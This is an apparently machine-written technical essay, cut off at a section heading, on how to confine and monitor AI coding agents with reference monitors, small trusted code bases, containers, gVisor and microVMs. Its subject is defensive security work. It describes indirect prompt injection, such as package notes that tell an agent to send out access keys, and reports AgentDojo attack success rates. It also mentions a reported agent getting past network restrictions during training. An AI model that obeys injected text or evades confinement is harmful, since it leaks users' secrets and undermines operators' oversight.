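# Minimal trusted computing bases and mediated input-output for auditing AI agents

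## Background: agents, trusted code and the reference monitor

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, edit files and use the network. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The software reads the model's output, carries out any command in it, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This loop can run for hundreds of steps before anyone reviews the outcome.

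An agent with that much access can do damage by mistake, through faulty training, or because somebody has manipulated it. Instead of relying on its good behavior, the operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, with only a few channels to the outside. Each channel goes through a small piece of trusted software that checks what passes through, blocks what isn't allowed, and keeps a record for later audit. These ideas come from operating-system security in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person using a shared computer.

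### What an agent does on a computer

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI read and write files, run shell commands, start sub-agents that work in parallel, fetch web pages, install third-party extensions and keep notes between sessions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that these are the duties of an operating system, but that agents mostly lack an operating system's protections. They looked in today's agents for 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks. They found a full counterpart for only 11 and no counterpart at all for 65, most of which were protections. Many of these verdicts rest on documentation and source code, but Li and colleagues' experiments on 25 of the mechanisms overturned only two. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

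Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix one failing automated test in a software project. The agent works in an isolated environment and does the following.

| Step | What the agent does | What crosses the edge of its environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Runs the failing test | Nothing |
| 2 | Installs a package that the fix needs | A request to a public package registry goes out; code and documentation come in |
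| 3 | Calls its model | The task and the material gathered so far go out to the model's provider; the next command comes in |
| 4 | Edits two files | Two writes to the developer's project |
| 5 | Returns the changes | A closing message and the changed project |

(Step 3 really recurs between all the others, since the model chooses each of them.)

The isolation boundary is the barrier between the agent and everything else. Channels are the permitted paths across it, such as those for files and network requests. An effect is an action by the agent that someone outside the boundary can observe. Saving a file to the developer's project is an effect, but running the test in step 1 or writing a temporary file that disappears with the environment is not.

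### How text can steer an agent

At step 3 the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the developer's request, the test output and the new package's documentation as one long text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. Suppose the package's author has added an instruction to the installation notes to send the project's access keys to some address. A human developer would find this odd, but the model may treat it as part of the job and produce a command that sends the keys.

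This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page, in a shared project file or in an incoming message, and never addresses the agent directly. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, note that several published attacks of this kind needed no software flaw, only permissions that the agent legitimately held. They also measured how often such attacks succeed on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's goal in the content an agent reads while it does simulated tasks in areas such as banking. An undefended agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, completed the attacker's goal in 47.0% of 629 cases. With Qwen3.6-35B, a newer open model, the figure was 28.3%.

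### What the operator has to trust

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that a fault in it can break the policy, whether or not it deserves the trust. If the repair job runs in a virtual machine, the TCB includes the processor and its firmware, the host computer's operating system, the software that runs the virtual machine, and the program that checks the channels. The design keeps the agent and its model outside the TCB so that the policy holds even if they misbehave.

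The enforcement core is the only part of this base that exists specifically to check, enforce and log the agent's effects. Its code can be short, but the TCB is always larger, because the core runs on an operating system and hardware whose faults would undo its work. A developer who quotes only the core's length therefore understates how much code one has to trust.

### The reference monitor

The U.S. Air Force faced an earlier form of this problem around 1970. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them needed to write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an expert panel, which assumed that a malicious user already had legitimate access. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user. The defense has to be in the part of the system that controls running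 programs, and it has to limit each program to the data and other programs that an outside authority has approved for that user.

The panel pictured the approvals as a matrix. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a program), each column for an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists what the subject may do with the object. For the repair job, the agent's row might read "read and write" under the project, "fetch" under the package registry, and nothing under the developer's private mail. A reference monitor checks every access against such a list. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

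- It must always be invoked. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can also disable it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The third requirement supports the first, because unless people can examine the whole mechanism, they have no reason to believe that it works correctly in all cases, or even that it always runs.

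A Honeywell system of the time shows how a design fails these tests. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write a device, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is treated as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Attackers had also broken into it repeatedly in authorized exercises. In Anderson's view, if a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

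*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, four of which matter most for agents.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any software, but it is especially important for protection because an error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, when users do not try forbidden paths. Finding such an error requires inspecting the code line by line, which is only feasible for a small amount of code.

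Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule grants it. One operator of the repair job might list the addresses the agent may contact, while another lists the addresses it may not. If the first forgets the package registry, step 2 fails and the developer notices within a minute. If the second forgets an address that should be blocked, the agent can reach it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone checks.

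Complete mediation means that no access or effect bypasses the check. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the main underpinning of a protection system and extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also advise suspicion of any scheme that gains speed by remembering earlier decisions, since permissions may have changed. Current agents often lack complete mediation. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that access checks sat in individual tools and did not cover the whole process, so one tool's refusal did not stop another from allowing the same access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports another case, in which an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached an outside service.

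Least privilege means that every program has only the permissions its job requires. The repair job needs access to one project and one package registry, but not to the developer's other projects or a key that can publish software. Narrow permissions limit the harm from any single error and shorten the list of programs that an auditor must examine when someone misuses a permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designers should either account for it or show that it does not matter.

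### Why a rule in the prompt does not qualify

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to write the restriction into its instructions, such as "never send keys to anyone". Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements.

The rule is a sentence in the model's input and influences the output to some degree, but no separate step invokes it to check each command before the command runs. It is also not tamper-proof, because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text. The installation notes can contradict it, assert an exception to it, or redefine its terms. Even without an attacker, the surrounding software may remove the rule during a long session when it shortens the accumulated text to make room. Enforcement can't be verified either, because it depends on the model itself, and nobody can analyze a large language model completely enough to show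 that it will comply in all cases.

Rules of this kind can still lower the risk. In the tests by Hempel and colleagues, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text cut attack success on AgentDojo from 28.3% to 14.4% with Qwen3.6-35B. With GPT-4.1, the same measure only reduced it from 47.0% to 44.6%, and marking untrusted text as data did not help (49.2%). Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. Such measures are a reasonable extra layer of defense, but their effect depends too much on the model for an auditor to rely on them.

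### Confinement and authorization

The monitor therefore has to run outside the agent, at the isolation boundary. Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, does this for agents whose internals the operator cannot inspect. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so coverage does not depend on how the agent acts.

The design separates two properties. Confinement is the guarantee that no effect gets out except by way of the monitor, and then only after the monitor has released it. Authorization is the decision about which effects it should release. (The word "confinement" had a narrower meaning in 1975. For Saltzer and Schroeder it meant letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program could not release the information.)

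Hempel and colleagues state confinement precisely. Let σ be the sequence of events that cross the boundary, in the order in which the monitor sees them, and let obs(σ) be the sequence of effects that the outside world can observe, in the order in which the monitor releases them. The orders can differ, because the monitor may hold an effect back while the agent carries on. An effect becomes irreversible at the moment it enters obs(σ). Three guarantees follow:

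1. Every effect in obs(σ) has passed the monitor.
2. No effect enters obs(σ), and so none becomes irreversible, before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never enters obs(σ).

In the repair job, if the monitor blocks one of the two file edits, that edit never reaches the developer's project. The guarantees hold however the monitor makes its decisions, and whether the agent's action results from an injected instruction, a model's hidden aims, a poisoned tool or an honest mistake.

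The guarantees follow almost immediately from the definitions, so they depend mainly on three assumptions. The first is that the mediated channels are the only ones. Any path the designers overlooked defeats all three guarantees. The second is that the model's provider does not collude with an attacker. Kairos needs this assumption because it treats the connection to the provider as internal to the agent, logging the traffic of step 3 but always letting it through. An operator who runs the model inside the environment can drop this assumption. The third is that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and correct. Here the paper assumes that the monitor is tamper-proof and small, which is part of what Anderson wanted people to establish. The TCB also includes the entire host, which is far bigger than the monitor.

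The threat model also excludes escapes from the isolation layer, covert channels (which hide information in, for example, the timing of permitted actions), attacks that only stop the system from working, and harm done by the agent's written answer alone.

### The confused deputy

Even if every assumption holds and confinement is perfect, the agent can still misuse the permissions the operator has given it, as a story from the 1970s shows.

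*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler was installed in a system directory called SYSX, and administrators had given it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

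Every check ran and gave the answer the rules prescribed. But the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the administrators and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy tried the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could not reject all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them, and checking for the billing file by name would have missed the other sensitive files in SYSX. He preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

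An agent that follows injected text is also a confused deputy. In the repair job, it has the developer's permission to write to the project, but it takes what to write from the installation notes. The entry in Anderson's matrix is "read and write" for both the honest fix and the planted change. Capabilities help less here than in the Tymshare case. The compiler could have kept its two sets of permissions separate if the system had supported it, but the model receives the developer's request and the attacker's sentence as one input and may use the developer's permission for the attacker's purpose. Least privilege limits the damage such an agent can do but can't eliminate it, because the agent needs permission to change the project in order to repair it.

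Someone or something therefore has to judge individual effects, and Hempel and colleagues claim no guarantee for that judgment. Their confinement holds against a fully hostile agent, while their authorization assumes a weaker opponent that follows injected instructions but does not deliberately disguise the data it passes on. Authorization also depends on decisions that can be wrong, so they measure how well it works rather than prove that it does.

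## The enforcement core and its size

Hempel and colleagues' guarantees assume that the monitor is correct. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to check this, so a designer has to decide what can safely stay out of the enforcement core.

### What the core has to contain

In step 2 of the repair job, the agent requests a package from a public registry. The core needs a parser that turns the agent's bytes into a destination and an operation, and a policy check that compares these with what the operator allows. It also needs an enforcement point, which must open the outside connection itself, because an agent with its own connection could ignore a refusal. A log writer records the request and the decision. The core also stores the credentials for outside services, which the agent should never hold, and often the key that signs the log.

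*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts these parts in their own virtual machine, next to the agent's. Its new code includes 552 lines for the engine that decides on file requests, 2,201 for the component that reads those requests and carries them out, and 1,731 for the log service. Deciding on file requests takes about a quarter as much code as reading them and carrying them out. For network requests and credentials, Airlock reuses the supervisor of OpenShell, an existing Nvidia program for running agents.

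A designer can also move some of these parts into a separate trusted program. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) keeps the log's signing key in a signer, a second process that the agent's virtual machine cannot reach. The program that handles the agent's requests then never needs the key, but the operator must also trust the signer.

### What can stay outside

A component belongs to the TCB if an attacker could break the policy by replacing it with their own program. Otherwise, it is outside the TCB, however much useful work it does.

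OpenShell, for instance, places a small program called a broker beside the agent. The broker catches the agent's attempts to open network connections and passes them to the supervisor. In Airlock, an attacker who takes over the broker can send the supervisor invented requests. But the supervisor checks each request before opening a connection, and the design gives the agent's virtual machine no other way to the network. In Tracekit Box, a similar helper inside the agent's virtual machine starts commands and works out which files have changed. The program on the host treats everything from this helper as hostile input and checks it again.

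The agent's framework, the software that turns the model's output into commands, should also stay outside the core. Many products put their checks in the framework, but Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, object that code running in a process can replace other code in the same process, including the check. Such a check also runs only when the framework calls it. The paper names two products from 2026, Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in which any program path without a hook goes unchecked. Dobrin and Chmiel are promoting their own system, but Li and colleagues found much the same weakness when they tested three coding agents.

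Tools are often third-party code. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that passes an inspection of its parameters but then starts other programs or opens files outside its declared scope. A core that relied on the tool's own description would miss this, so the core has to check the files and connections the tool actually opens.

A language model judge is a harder case because it reads text that an attacker may have written, and nobody can analyze the model completely. It can still help if it can only refuse requests. Suppose fixed rules limit the repair job to one project and one registry, and a judge must also approve each request. An attacker who fools the judge gets only what the rules already permitted. If the judge can allow something that the rules alone would block, its mistakes can break the policy, so it is part of the TCB.

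AgentKernel falls in between. Its rules pass ambiguous or high-impact cases to an optional model inside the kernel, which can ask a human to confirm. A lower layer then limits the tool's access to files and the network, regardless of the model's output. The operator doesn't have to trust the model for those limits, but does for any finer distinction.

### What "fixed" means

Even a tiny core offers little protection if the agent can reconfigure it. Four systems from 2026 keep different things fixed.

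The Unfireable Safety Kernel is a separate process written in Rust. Programs ask it for permission through a set of network endpoints fixed at compile time. To add an endpoint, the operator has to recompile and redeploy the kernel, so an agent cannot use the kernel's own interface to extend what the kernel will authorize. Under a rule Dobrin and Chmiel call "no kernel, no agent", the agent does not start if it cannot reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel stays unreachable for longer than a set time.

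This arrangement depends on other software. The Linux service manager, or Kubernetes on a cluster of machines, ties the agent's lifetime to the kernel's. Requests pass through four checkpoints before reaching the kernel, including a web server and a hook at each tool call, and the build fails if any of the four is missing. A mistake in any of this software could let the agent bypass the kernel, so all of it is also part of the TCB.

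Operators still need to change some permissions while the system runs, such as which software modules a program may load. The kernel checks these changes before passing them to a second process, written in Python. It accepts them only from callers with a particular role, limits the number and length of the patterns they contain, and rejects patterns that could take very long to evaluate. An empty list of patterns for a path means "allow everything", which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Dobrin and Chmiel treat setting an empty list as a privileged operation, but under that principle an empty list would mean "allow nothing".

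*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a narrower core. Its system, PunkGo, has a kernel that validates and records actions but never carries them out. The kernel checks that an action's target is on the agent's list and that the agent has enough budget left for the action. The budget keeps any one agent from flooding the system. The kernel then adds the action to its log. If the action is a command, the agent runs it and submits the exit code along with hashes (short digests) of the input and output. The kernel checks that these have the right format, but not that they correspond to anything real.

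PunkGo's kernel therefore needs no code for starting programs, isolating them or stopping them after a time limit. But it has no enforcement point in the sense described above, because it can reject an action from the record but cannot by itself stop the agent from performing it. An agent that acts without submitting the action to the kernel leaves no record. Zhang leaves sandboxing to whoever performs the action. To get confinement as Hempel and colleagues define it, an operator would have to build a barrier around the agent and route every effect through the kernel.

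Authority in PunkGo starts with humans. Only a human can create an agent, and the kernel refuses any change not covered by a grant. A human can also issue a temporary grant with its own budget. An agent with such a grant may pass part of it to another agent, but never more than it has.

AgentKernel gives the agent a fixed set of three adapters for reaching its model, tools and storage. A new kind of capability requires a new adapter rather than an exception to this rule. Zou and colleagues add that the adapters are useful only if the agent keeps no credential or direct connection that reaches the same resources another way.

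Policy in AgentKernel can change, but no single party can widen it alone. The effective set of permissions is an intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is the maximum that the agent's developer declared, S_ops is what the operator granted, and S_ctx is what the kernel allows in the current context. If the operator of the repair job adds a second package registry that the developer did not declare, the agent still cannot reach it. A careless operator can therefore open up at most what the developer declared.

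Airlock's firmware holds a rule about which virtual machines may communicate, and nobody can change that rule once it is installed. The user supplies the policies for files and network addresses through the supervising virtual machine, where the agent cannot reach them.

### Counting trusted code

Abdollahi and colleagues list the lines of code they added for each component of Airlock. The total varies greatly depending on which components are counted. The last three figures below are sums of their entries.

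| What the count includes | Lines |
| --- | --- |
| The engine that decides on file requests | 552 |
| Everything they added to the supervising virtual machine | 8,830 |
| The same, plus 629 lines in the firmware | 9,459 |
| The same, plus 2,472 lines in the operating-system kernels of the two virtual machines | 11,931 |

The last figure is too high, because some of those kernel lines run only in the agent's virtual machine, which the design does not trust. Abdollahi and colleagues do not split them. (Another 679 lines went into the host computer's software, which Airlock doesn't trust either.)

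All four figures cover only new code. The supervising virtual machine also runs a full Linux kernel, with millions of lines of source code, and the OpenShell supervisor, which decides on every network request. Abdollahi and colleagues count both as trusted, along with the existing firmware and the processor beneath them. Airlock does shrink the TCB substantially by excluding the host's operating system and the software that runs the virtual machines.

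Tracekit Box keeps that item in. Ghosh gives its size as about 25,600 lines of Go, excluding tests. The helper in the agent's virtual machine has 3,142 of those lines and does not need to be trusted, and another 566 only produce a table of published runs. That leaves just under 22,000 lines. About half of them are in two packages, the daemon that manages virtual machines, commands and file changes (6,165 lines) and the proxy that handles network traffic and credentials (4,590 lines).

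The count excludes the signer, which is a separate project. It also excludes Firecracker (the program that runs the virtual machines), the host's Linux kernel, the Go standard library, and the Git and disk tools that the daemon calls.

Tracekit Box's core has more than twice as many counted lines as Airlock's, but the counts are not a reliable comparison of size because they cover different components. Ghosh wrote a network proxy from scratch, while Abdollahi and colleagues took theirs from OpenShell and so did not have to count it. Any project can reduce its line count this way without reducing its TCB.

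AgentKernel has a narrow interface of three adapters, but Zou and colleagues state that this does not make its TCB small. They point out that AgentKernel's own kernel, behind the adapters, handles identity, input filtering, memory and execution, and that the remote registry that issues agent identities must also be trusted. Their list of trusted components is still too short. The only part of the host's operating-system kernel it names is eBPF, which AgentKernel uses to block forbidden file and network access. Their threat model assumes that the whole host kernel is uncompromised, so the list should include all of it.

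The NanoClaw project, an open-source personal assistant that runs its agents in containers, reports about 4,000 lines of code, against roughly 400,000 for OpenClaw, a popular agent with similar functions. One person can read 4,000 lines carefully, but nobody will do that with 400,000, so NanoClaw is easier to audit. However, the count covers only the project's own source code, not the container runtime, the host kernel that all the containers share, or the libraries NanoClaw depends on.

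The ratio of 100 to 1 does not compare TCBs either, because it ignores where the code runs. Abdollahi and colleagues used OpenClaw itself as the agent in their experiments and ran all of it in the untrusted virtual machine, so the operator did not have to trust any of its code for containment.

### Formal verification

Formal verification goes further than the tests Anderson asked for by producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. These proofs take a great deal of work per line of code, which gives designers another reason to keep the core small.

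The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, nearly all in C. Its developers proved that the C code always behaves as its abstract specification prescribes. Later proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs apart according to the capabilities they hold. The original proof assumed that the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Zhang notes that it also offers no defense against physical attacks on the hardware.

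A monitor running on seL4 would have a far more dependable kernel than one running on Linux, but somebody would still have to verify the monitor's own parser and policy check. The systems described here do not use seL4. Airlock and Tracekit Box run on Linux, and Zhang tested PunkGo on Windows. Zhang calls PunkGo's kernel "verified", but supports this only with proof sketches and tests of five properties, and lists machine-checked proofs as future work.

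Dobrin and Chmiel do have a machine-checked proof of running code, though it covers very little. It concerns the circuit breaker, a client-side component that cuts off requests when the kernel stops answering. One function decides whether a request may go ahead, and it takes three inputs:

- the breaker's state, which is closed (normal operation), open (cut off) or half-open (trying out whether the kernel is back)
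- whether the waiting period after a cut-off has passed
- whether a trial request is already under way

Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the function lets a request through only if the breaker is closed, or half-open with no trial under way, or open with the waiting period over. The inputs have only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and an ordinary test also runs all twelve, so the proof adds almost nothing to the test. A second proof covers how the checkpoints combine, but it applies to a model of the system, not its code.

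Dobrin and Chmiel say they have tested the signature checks, the log and the policy evaluation but have not proved them correct. They also leave open whether the breaker always has up-to-date inputs when the system is overloaded. A proof would be much more valuable for a parser, because nobody can list all its possible inputs.

### Do fewer lines mean fewer faults?

Saltzer and Schroeder argue for small mechanisms because people have to inspect the code, and they can read only so much of it. This is a good reason to prefer 5,000 lines to 500,000. It is a weaker reason to prefer 5,000 to 20,000, because at those sizes what the code does may matter more than its length.

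Ghosh fuzz-tested 15 functions of Tracekit Box, feeding each one large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see whether it misbehaved. The tests found nine faults, all since fixed. Six were in the network proxy, which makes up 18% of the code. The daemon is a third longer than the proxy and had one. The proxy got more tests than any other package, but this does not explain the difference, since its five tests found six faults and the other ten found three. The numbers are small, and Ghosh aimed the tests at code that reads hostile input, so they do not give a fault rate for the whole program. They do fit the view that parsing is the main source of faults. The proxy has to recognize network addresses in many notations, read the opening of encrypted connections, and find a credential in a web response in whatever encoding it appears.

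Some of the faults came from mismatches in how two programs interpreted the same input. In one case, Git and Tracekit Box could read the same set of file changes differently. In another, the proxy and a server further along could interpret a request's destination differently, so a real credential might have reached another site while the log recorded only the permitted one. Both programs could be short and work exactly as their developers intended, so counting the lines in either would not reveal the problem.

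Dobrin and Chmiel had a similar difficulty when they rewrote their kernel from Python to Rust. On 1,000 generated requests, the old and new versions gave identical output except in four fields that they expected to differ. After deployment, they began a daily comparison over the real connection between the Rust kernel and the Python policy process. The first run found nine discrepancies that an earlier, sampled check had missed, including differences in the order of checks and in the handling of malformed requests. Some of the nine may not have been kernel faults, since Dobrin and Chmiel's categories for them include outdated test cases.

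The risk of errors in the core also depends on its programming language. Dobrin and Chmiel cite Google's estimate that about 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser were memory errors, a class that Rust largely prevents. A thousand lines of C in Airlock's firmware therefore carry a different risk from a thousand lines of Rust in its file-policy engine. But a memory-safe language addresses only that class. Go also prevents most memory errors, and the nine faults that Ghosh describes are all logic errors.

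Counting interfaces has the same weakness as counting lines. Tracekit Box's virtual machine has only three ports to the host, but one of them carries all the agent's web requests and encrypted connections. A reviewer needs to know how many formats the trusted code must interpret, and whether another program will interpret the same bytes again. Designers can reduce both. For four of the nine faults, Ghosh's fix was to refuse the odd input instead of adding code to interpret it, which hardly changes the line count but leaves the reviewer fewer cases to check.

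## The isolation boundary: containers, virtual machines and protected hardware

The enforcement core can only check requests that reach it, so the isolation boundary must leave the agent no way to access a file, a network or another program except through the core.

Programs normally do these things through the operating system's kernel. For example, the test program in step 1 of the repair job cannot read a source file from the disk itself. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel, and the processor switches from running the program to running the kernel. The kernel checks the request, fetches the data and returns control to the program. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles the call and in how much of the host's code the agent can reach through such calls.

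### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host, whose kernel restricts what they can see and do. Linux enforces these restrictions with several separate mechanisms.

Namespaces give the container its own view of the filesystem, the process tree and the network. The agent in the repair job finds what looks like a small Linux system, and it has no names for anything else on the machine. Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes it can use. Linux also divides the administrator's power into capabilities, such as the right to reconfigure the network, and the operator can take all of them away. (These have little in common with the capabilities that Hardy preferred, which identify particular files.)

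A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at every system call, before carrying it out. The filter can refuse a call based on its number or arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer into the calling program's memory, and programs pass file names as pointers. Seccomp can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it can't block a private key while allowing a project file. The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately, because a program could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends seccomp as one tool among several for people who build sandboxes.

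Landlock can tell the two files apart. A program uses Landlock to restrict itself and every process it later starts, and it can add restrictions but never remove them (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A rule names a directory and what the program may do beneath it. For the repair job, the rules might allow reading files and running programs under the system directories, and writing only under the project. If several sets of rules apply, each must allow an access, so a later set can't loosen an earlier one.

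Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses, so they cannot distinguish the package registry from any other site on the same port. Older kernels also support fewer restrictions. Limits on TCP connections arrived with version 4 of Landlock's interface, and limits on UDP with version 10. Salaün's sample code leaves out whatever restrictions the running kernel doesn't support, and skips them all without an error if the kernel has no Landlock. This is sensible for an ordinary application that wants whatever extra protection is available, but under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, an agent would refuse to start.

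Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run its Claude Code agent, combines most of these mechanisms in one hardened Docker configuration:

| Setting | What it takes away from the agent |
| --- | --- |
| No network interface | All direct connections and name lookups; what remains is a socket to a proxy outside the container |
| Only the project directory mounted | The developer's other files, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials |
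| Read-only root filesystem | Lasting changes to the container's programs and settings |
| Small temporary directories in memory | Files that outlive the job, and running programs directly from those directories |
| Unprivileged user | Administrator rights inside the container |
| No Linux capabilities | Special powers such as reconfiguring the network |
| No new privileges | Regaining rights through a program that always runs as its owner |
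| Seccomp filter | System calls the job doesn't need (Docker's default filter blocks about 44) |
| Limits of 2 GB of memory, 2 processors and 100 processes | The means to exhaust the host's resources |

The guide mounts the project read-only, which suits an agent that only analyzes code, but the repair job has to write. For such jobs Anthropic suggests an overlay filesystem, which shows the agent a writable copy of the project but stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them. However, Landlock treats the layers of an overlay and the combined view as unrelated directories, so a rule for the original project directory does not restrict the view in which the agent works.

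Anthropic also warns that mounting a project read-only can still expose passwords and access keys, because developers often keep them in files next to their code. The operator has to exclude those files before mounting the project.

The test program's system call goes straight from the container to the host's kernel. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the file name in the container's own view, applies the Landlock rules and ordinary file permissions, and reads the file. These checks are all part of the kernel they are supposed to protect. If any system call that the filter allows has an exploitable fault, an attacker may gain control of the kernel and can then bypass all the checks. The entire host kernel therefore belongs to the TCB. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative to ordinary containers, describe a program in this position as "only one system call away from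 host compromise".

The operator can reduce the exposure by narrowing the seccomp filter to the system calls that the job needs. This works well for a web server, which does much the same thing every day. A coding agent runs compilers, package installers and programs it has just written, so nobody knows in advance which calls it will need. A filter broad enough for all of these has to leave most of the kernel exposed.

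Red Hat, which ships OpenShell as part of its AI platform, describes Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces as three independent layers of enforcement. They are independent in that each blocks different things, so a gap in the operator's file rules does not open the network. But all three run in the same kernel, so they protect much less against a kernel fault than three separate layers would.

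### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. This second kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, filesystems and network stack.

To the agent, the sandbox looks like a Linux machine. If the agent lists the running processes, it gets the Sentry's own table, and none of the entries is a real process on the host. If it asks for the kernel's start-up log, the Sentry generates a fake one. An agent can be the root user in the sandbox without any special rights on the host, as Perot and Chen (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*.

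When the test program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. The Sentry handles some calls without involving the host's kernel, such as a program's request for its own process number, which the Sentry looks up in its table. Opening a file in the project takes more steps. When the directfs setting is off, the Sentry cannot open files on the host, so it sends a request to a helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file and passes back a handle. The Sentry then reads through that handle with its own system call. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes the agent's call through to the host, so programs in the sandbox cannot use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

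To reach the host through kernel faults, an attacker now has to find two, one in the Sentry and one in the host's kernel, which share no code. The second fault is also harder to find than it would be from a container. The host's kernel restricts the Sentry with namespaces and a seccomp filter, which can be short because the Sentry's needs do not depend on the agent's programs. The filter blocks creating sockets and opening files unless the operator uses the host's network directly or has directfs on.

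gVisor doesn't take the host's kernel out of the TCB. The Sentry runs on that kernel and relies on it for the filter, for limits on memory and processor time, and for defenses against side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing. What gVisor does is make the kernel's faults much harder to reach. The software that starts containers also remains in the TCB, because a fault there could start the agent without gVisor at all.

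Perot and Chen call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" for autonomous agents. It is not sufficient, because it does not decide which files and addresses an agent should have access to. But it is not necessary either, because a virtual machine also keeps the agent away from the host's kernel.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware isolates the machine from the host. The test program's system call goes to this guest kernel, which usually handles it without the host. Control passes to the host only when the guest needs something from outside, such as a block of data from its disk.

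Most virtual machines handle such a request through a standard called virtio, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe in detail because Airlock modifies it. A driver in the guest kernel writes the request into memory shared with the host, adds the request's address to a queue, and sends a signal. A program on the host finds the request in the queue, carries it out with its own system calls, writes the answer into the shared memory, and signals back.

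The guest kernel is usually Linux, with millions of lines of code, like the host's, but the operator does not have to trust it. An attacker who takes it over becomes administrator of a machine with nothing else on it. The attacker can then put any bytes into the queues, so the host's program has to treat everything in them as hostile. The components that must be correct are the processor, the hypervisor (on Linux, KVM, which is part of the host's kernel), the program that emulates the devices, and the rest of the host's kernel, on which that program runs.

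A large part of the risk comes from device emulation, and a microVM reduces that risk by offering very few devices. Two examples are Firecracker, which Amazon developed for short cloud jobs, and Cloud Hypervisor, which Hempel and colleagues use for Kairos. Both start fast enough that the operator can give each job a new machine and discard it afterwards.

Ghosh's Tracekit Box runs the agent in a minimal Firecracker VM that has disks but no network card. Apart from the disks, the VM's only connection to the host is a vsock, a socket that links a virtual machine to its host without a network. The vsock's three ports carry the host's commands to the VM, the agent's outgoing web traffic, and a start-up configuration that the host sends once before closing the port. Because the VM has no network card, the agent can't look up network names itself, so it can't hide data in those lookups.

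The root disk is read-only, and changes to it stay in memory until the job ends. The project sits on a second read-only disk with an initially empty writable layer on top. The helper in the VM later uses that layer to work out what the agent changed. When Tracekit Box builds the project disk, it leaves out the project's version history and files that usually hold credentials.

Firecracker comes with a jailer, a program that runs the Firecracker process in a restricted environment on the host. Tracekit Box does not use the jailer yet, so an attacker who broke out of the virtual machine into the Firecracker process would face a seccomp filter but not the jailer's additional restrictions.

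A microVM does not clearly isolate better than gVisor, despite its hardware support. gVisor's developers argue that emulating a device can be more complicated than answering a system call, and that the host programs that emulate devices often run with few restrictions. The developers have an interest in this argument, but Anthropic makes the same point and gives both technologies its top rating for isolation strength, provided the operator sets them up correctly. How the two compare depends on which devices the VM has and how tightly the host confines the program that emulates them.

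### Confidential VMs and Airlock

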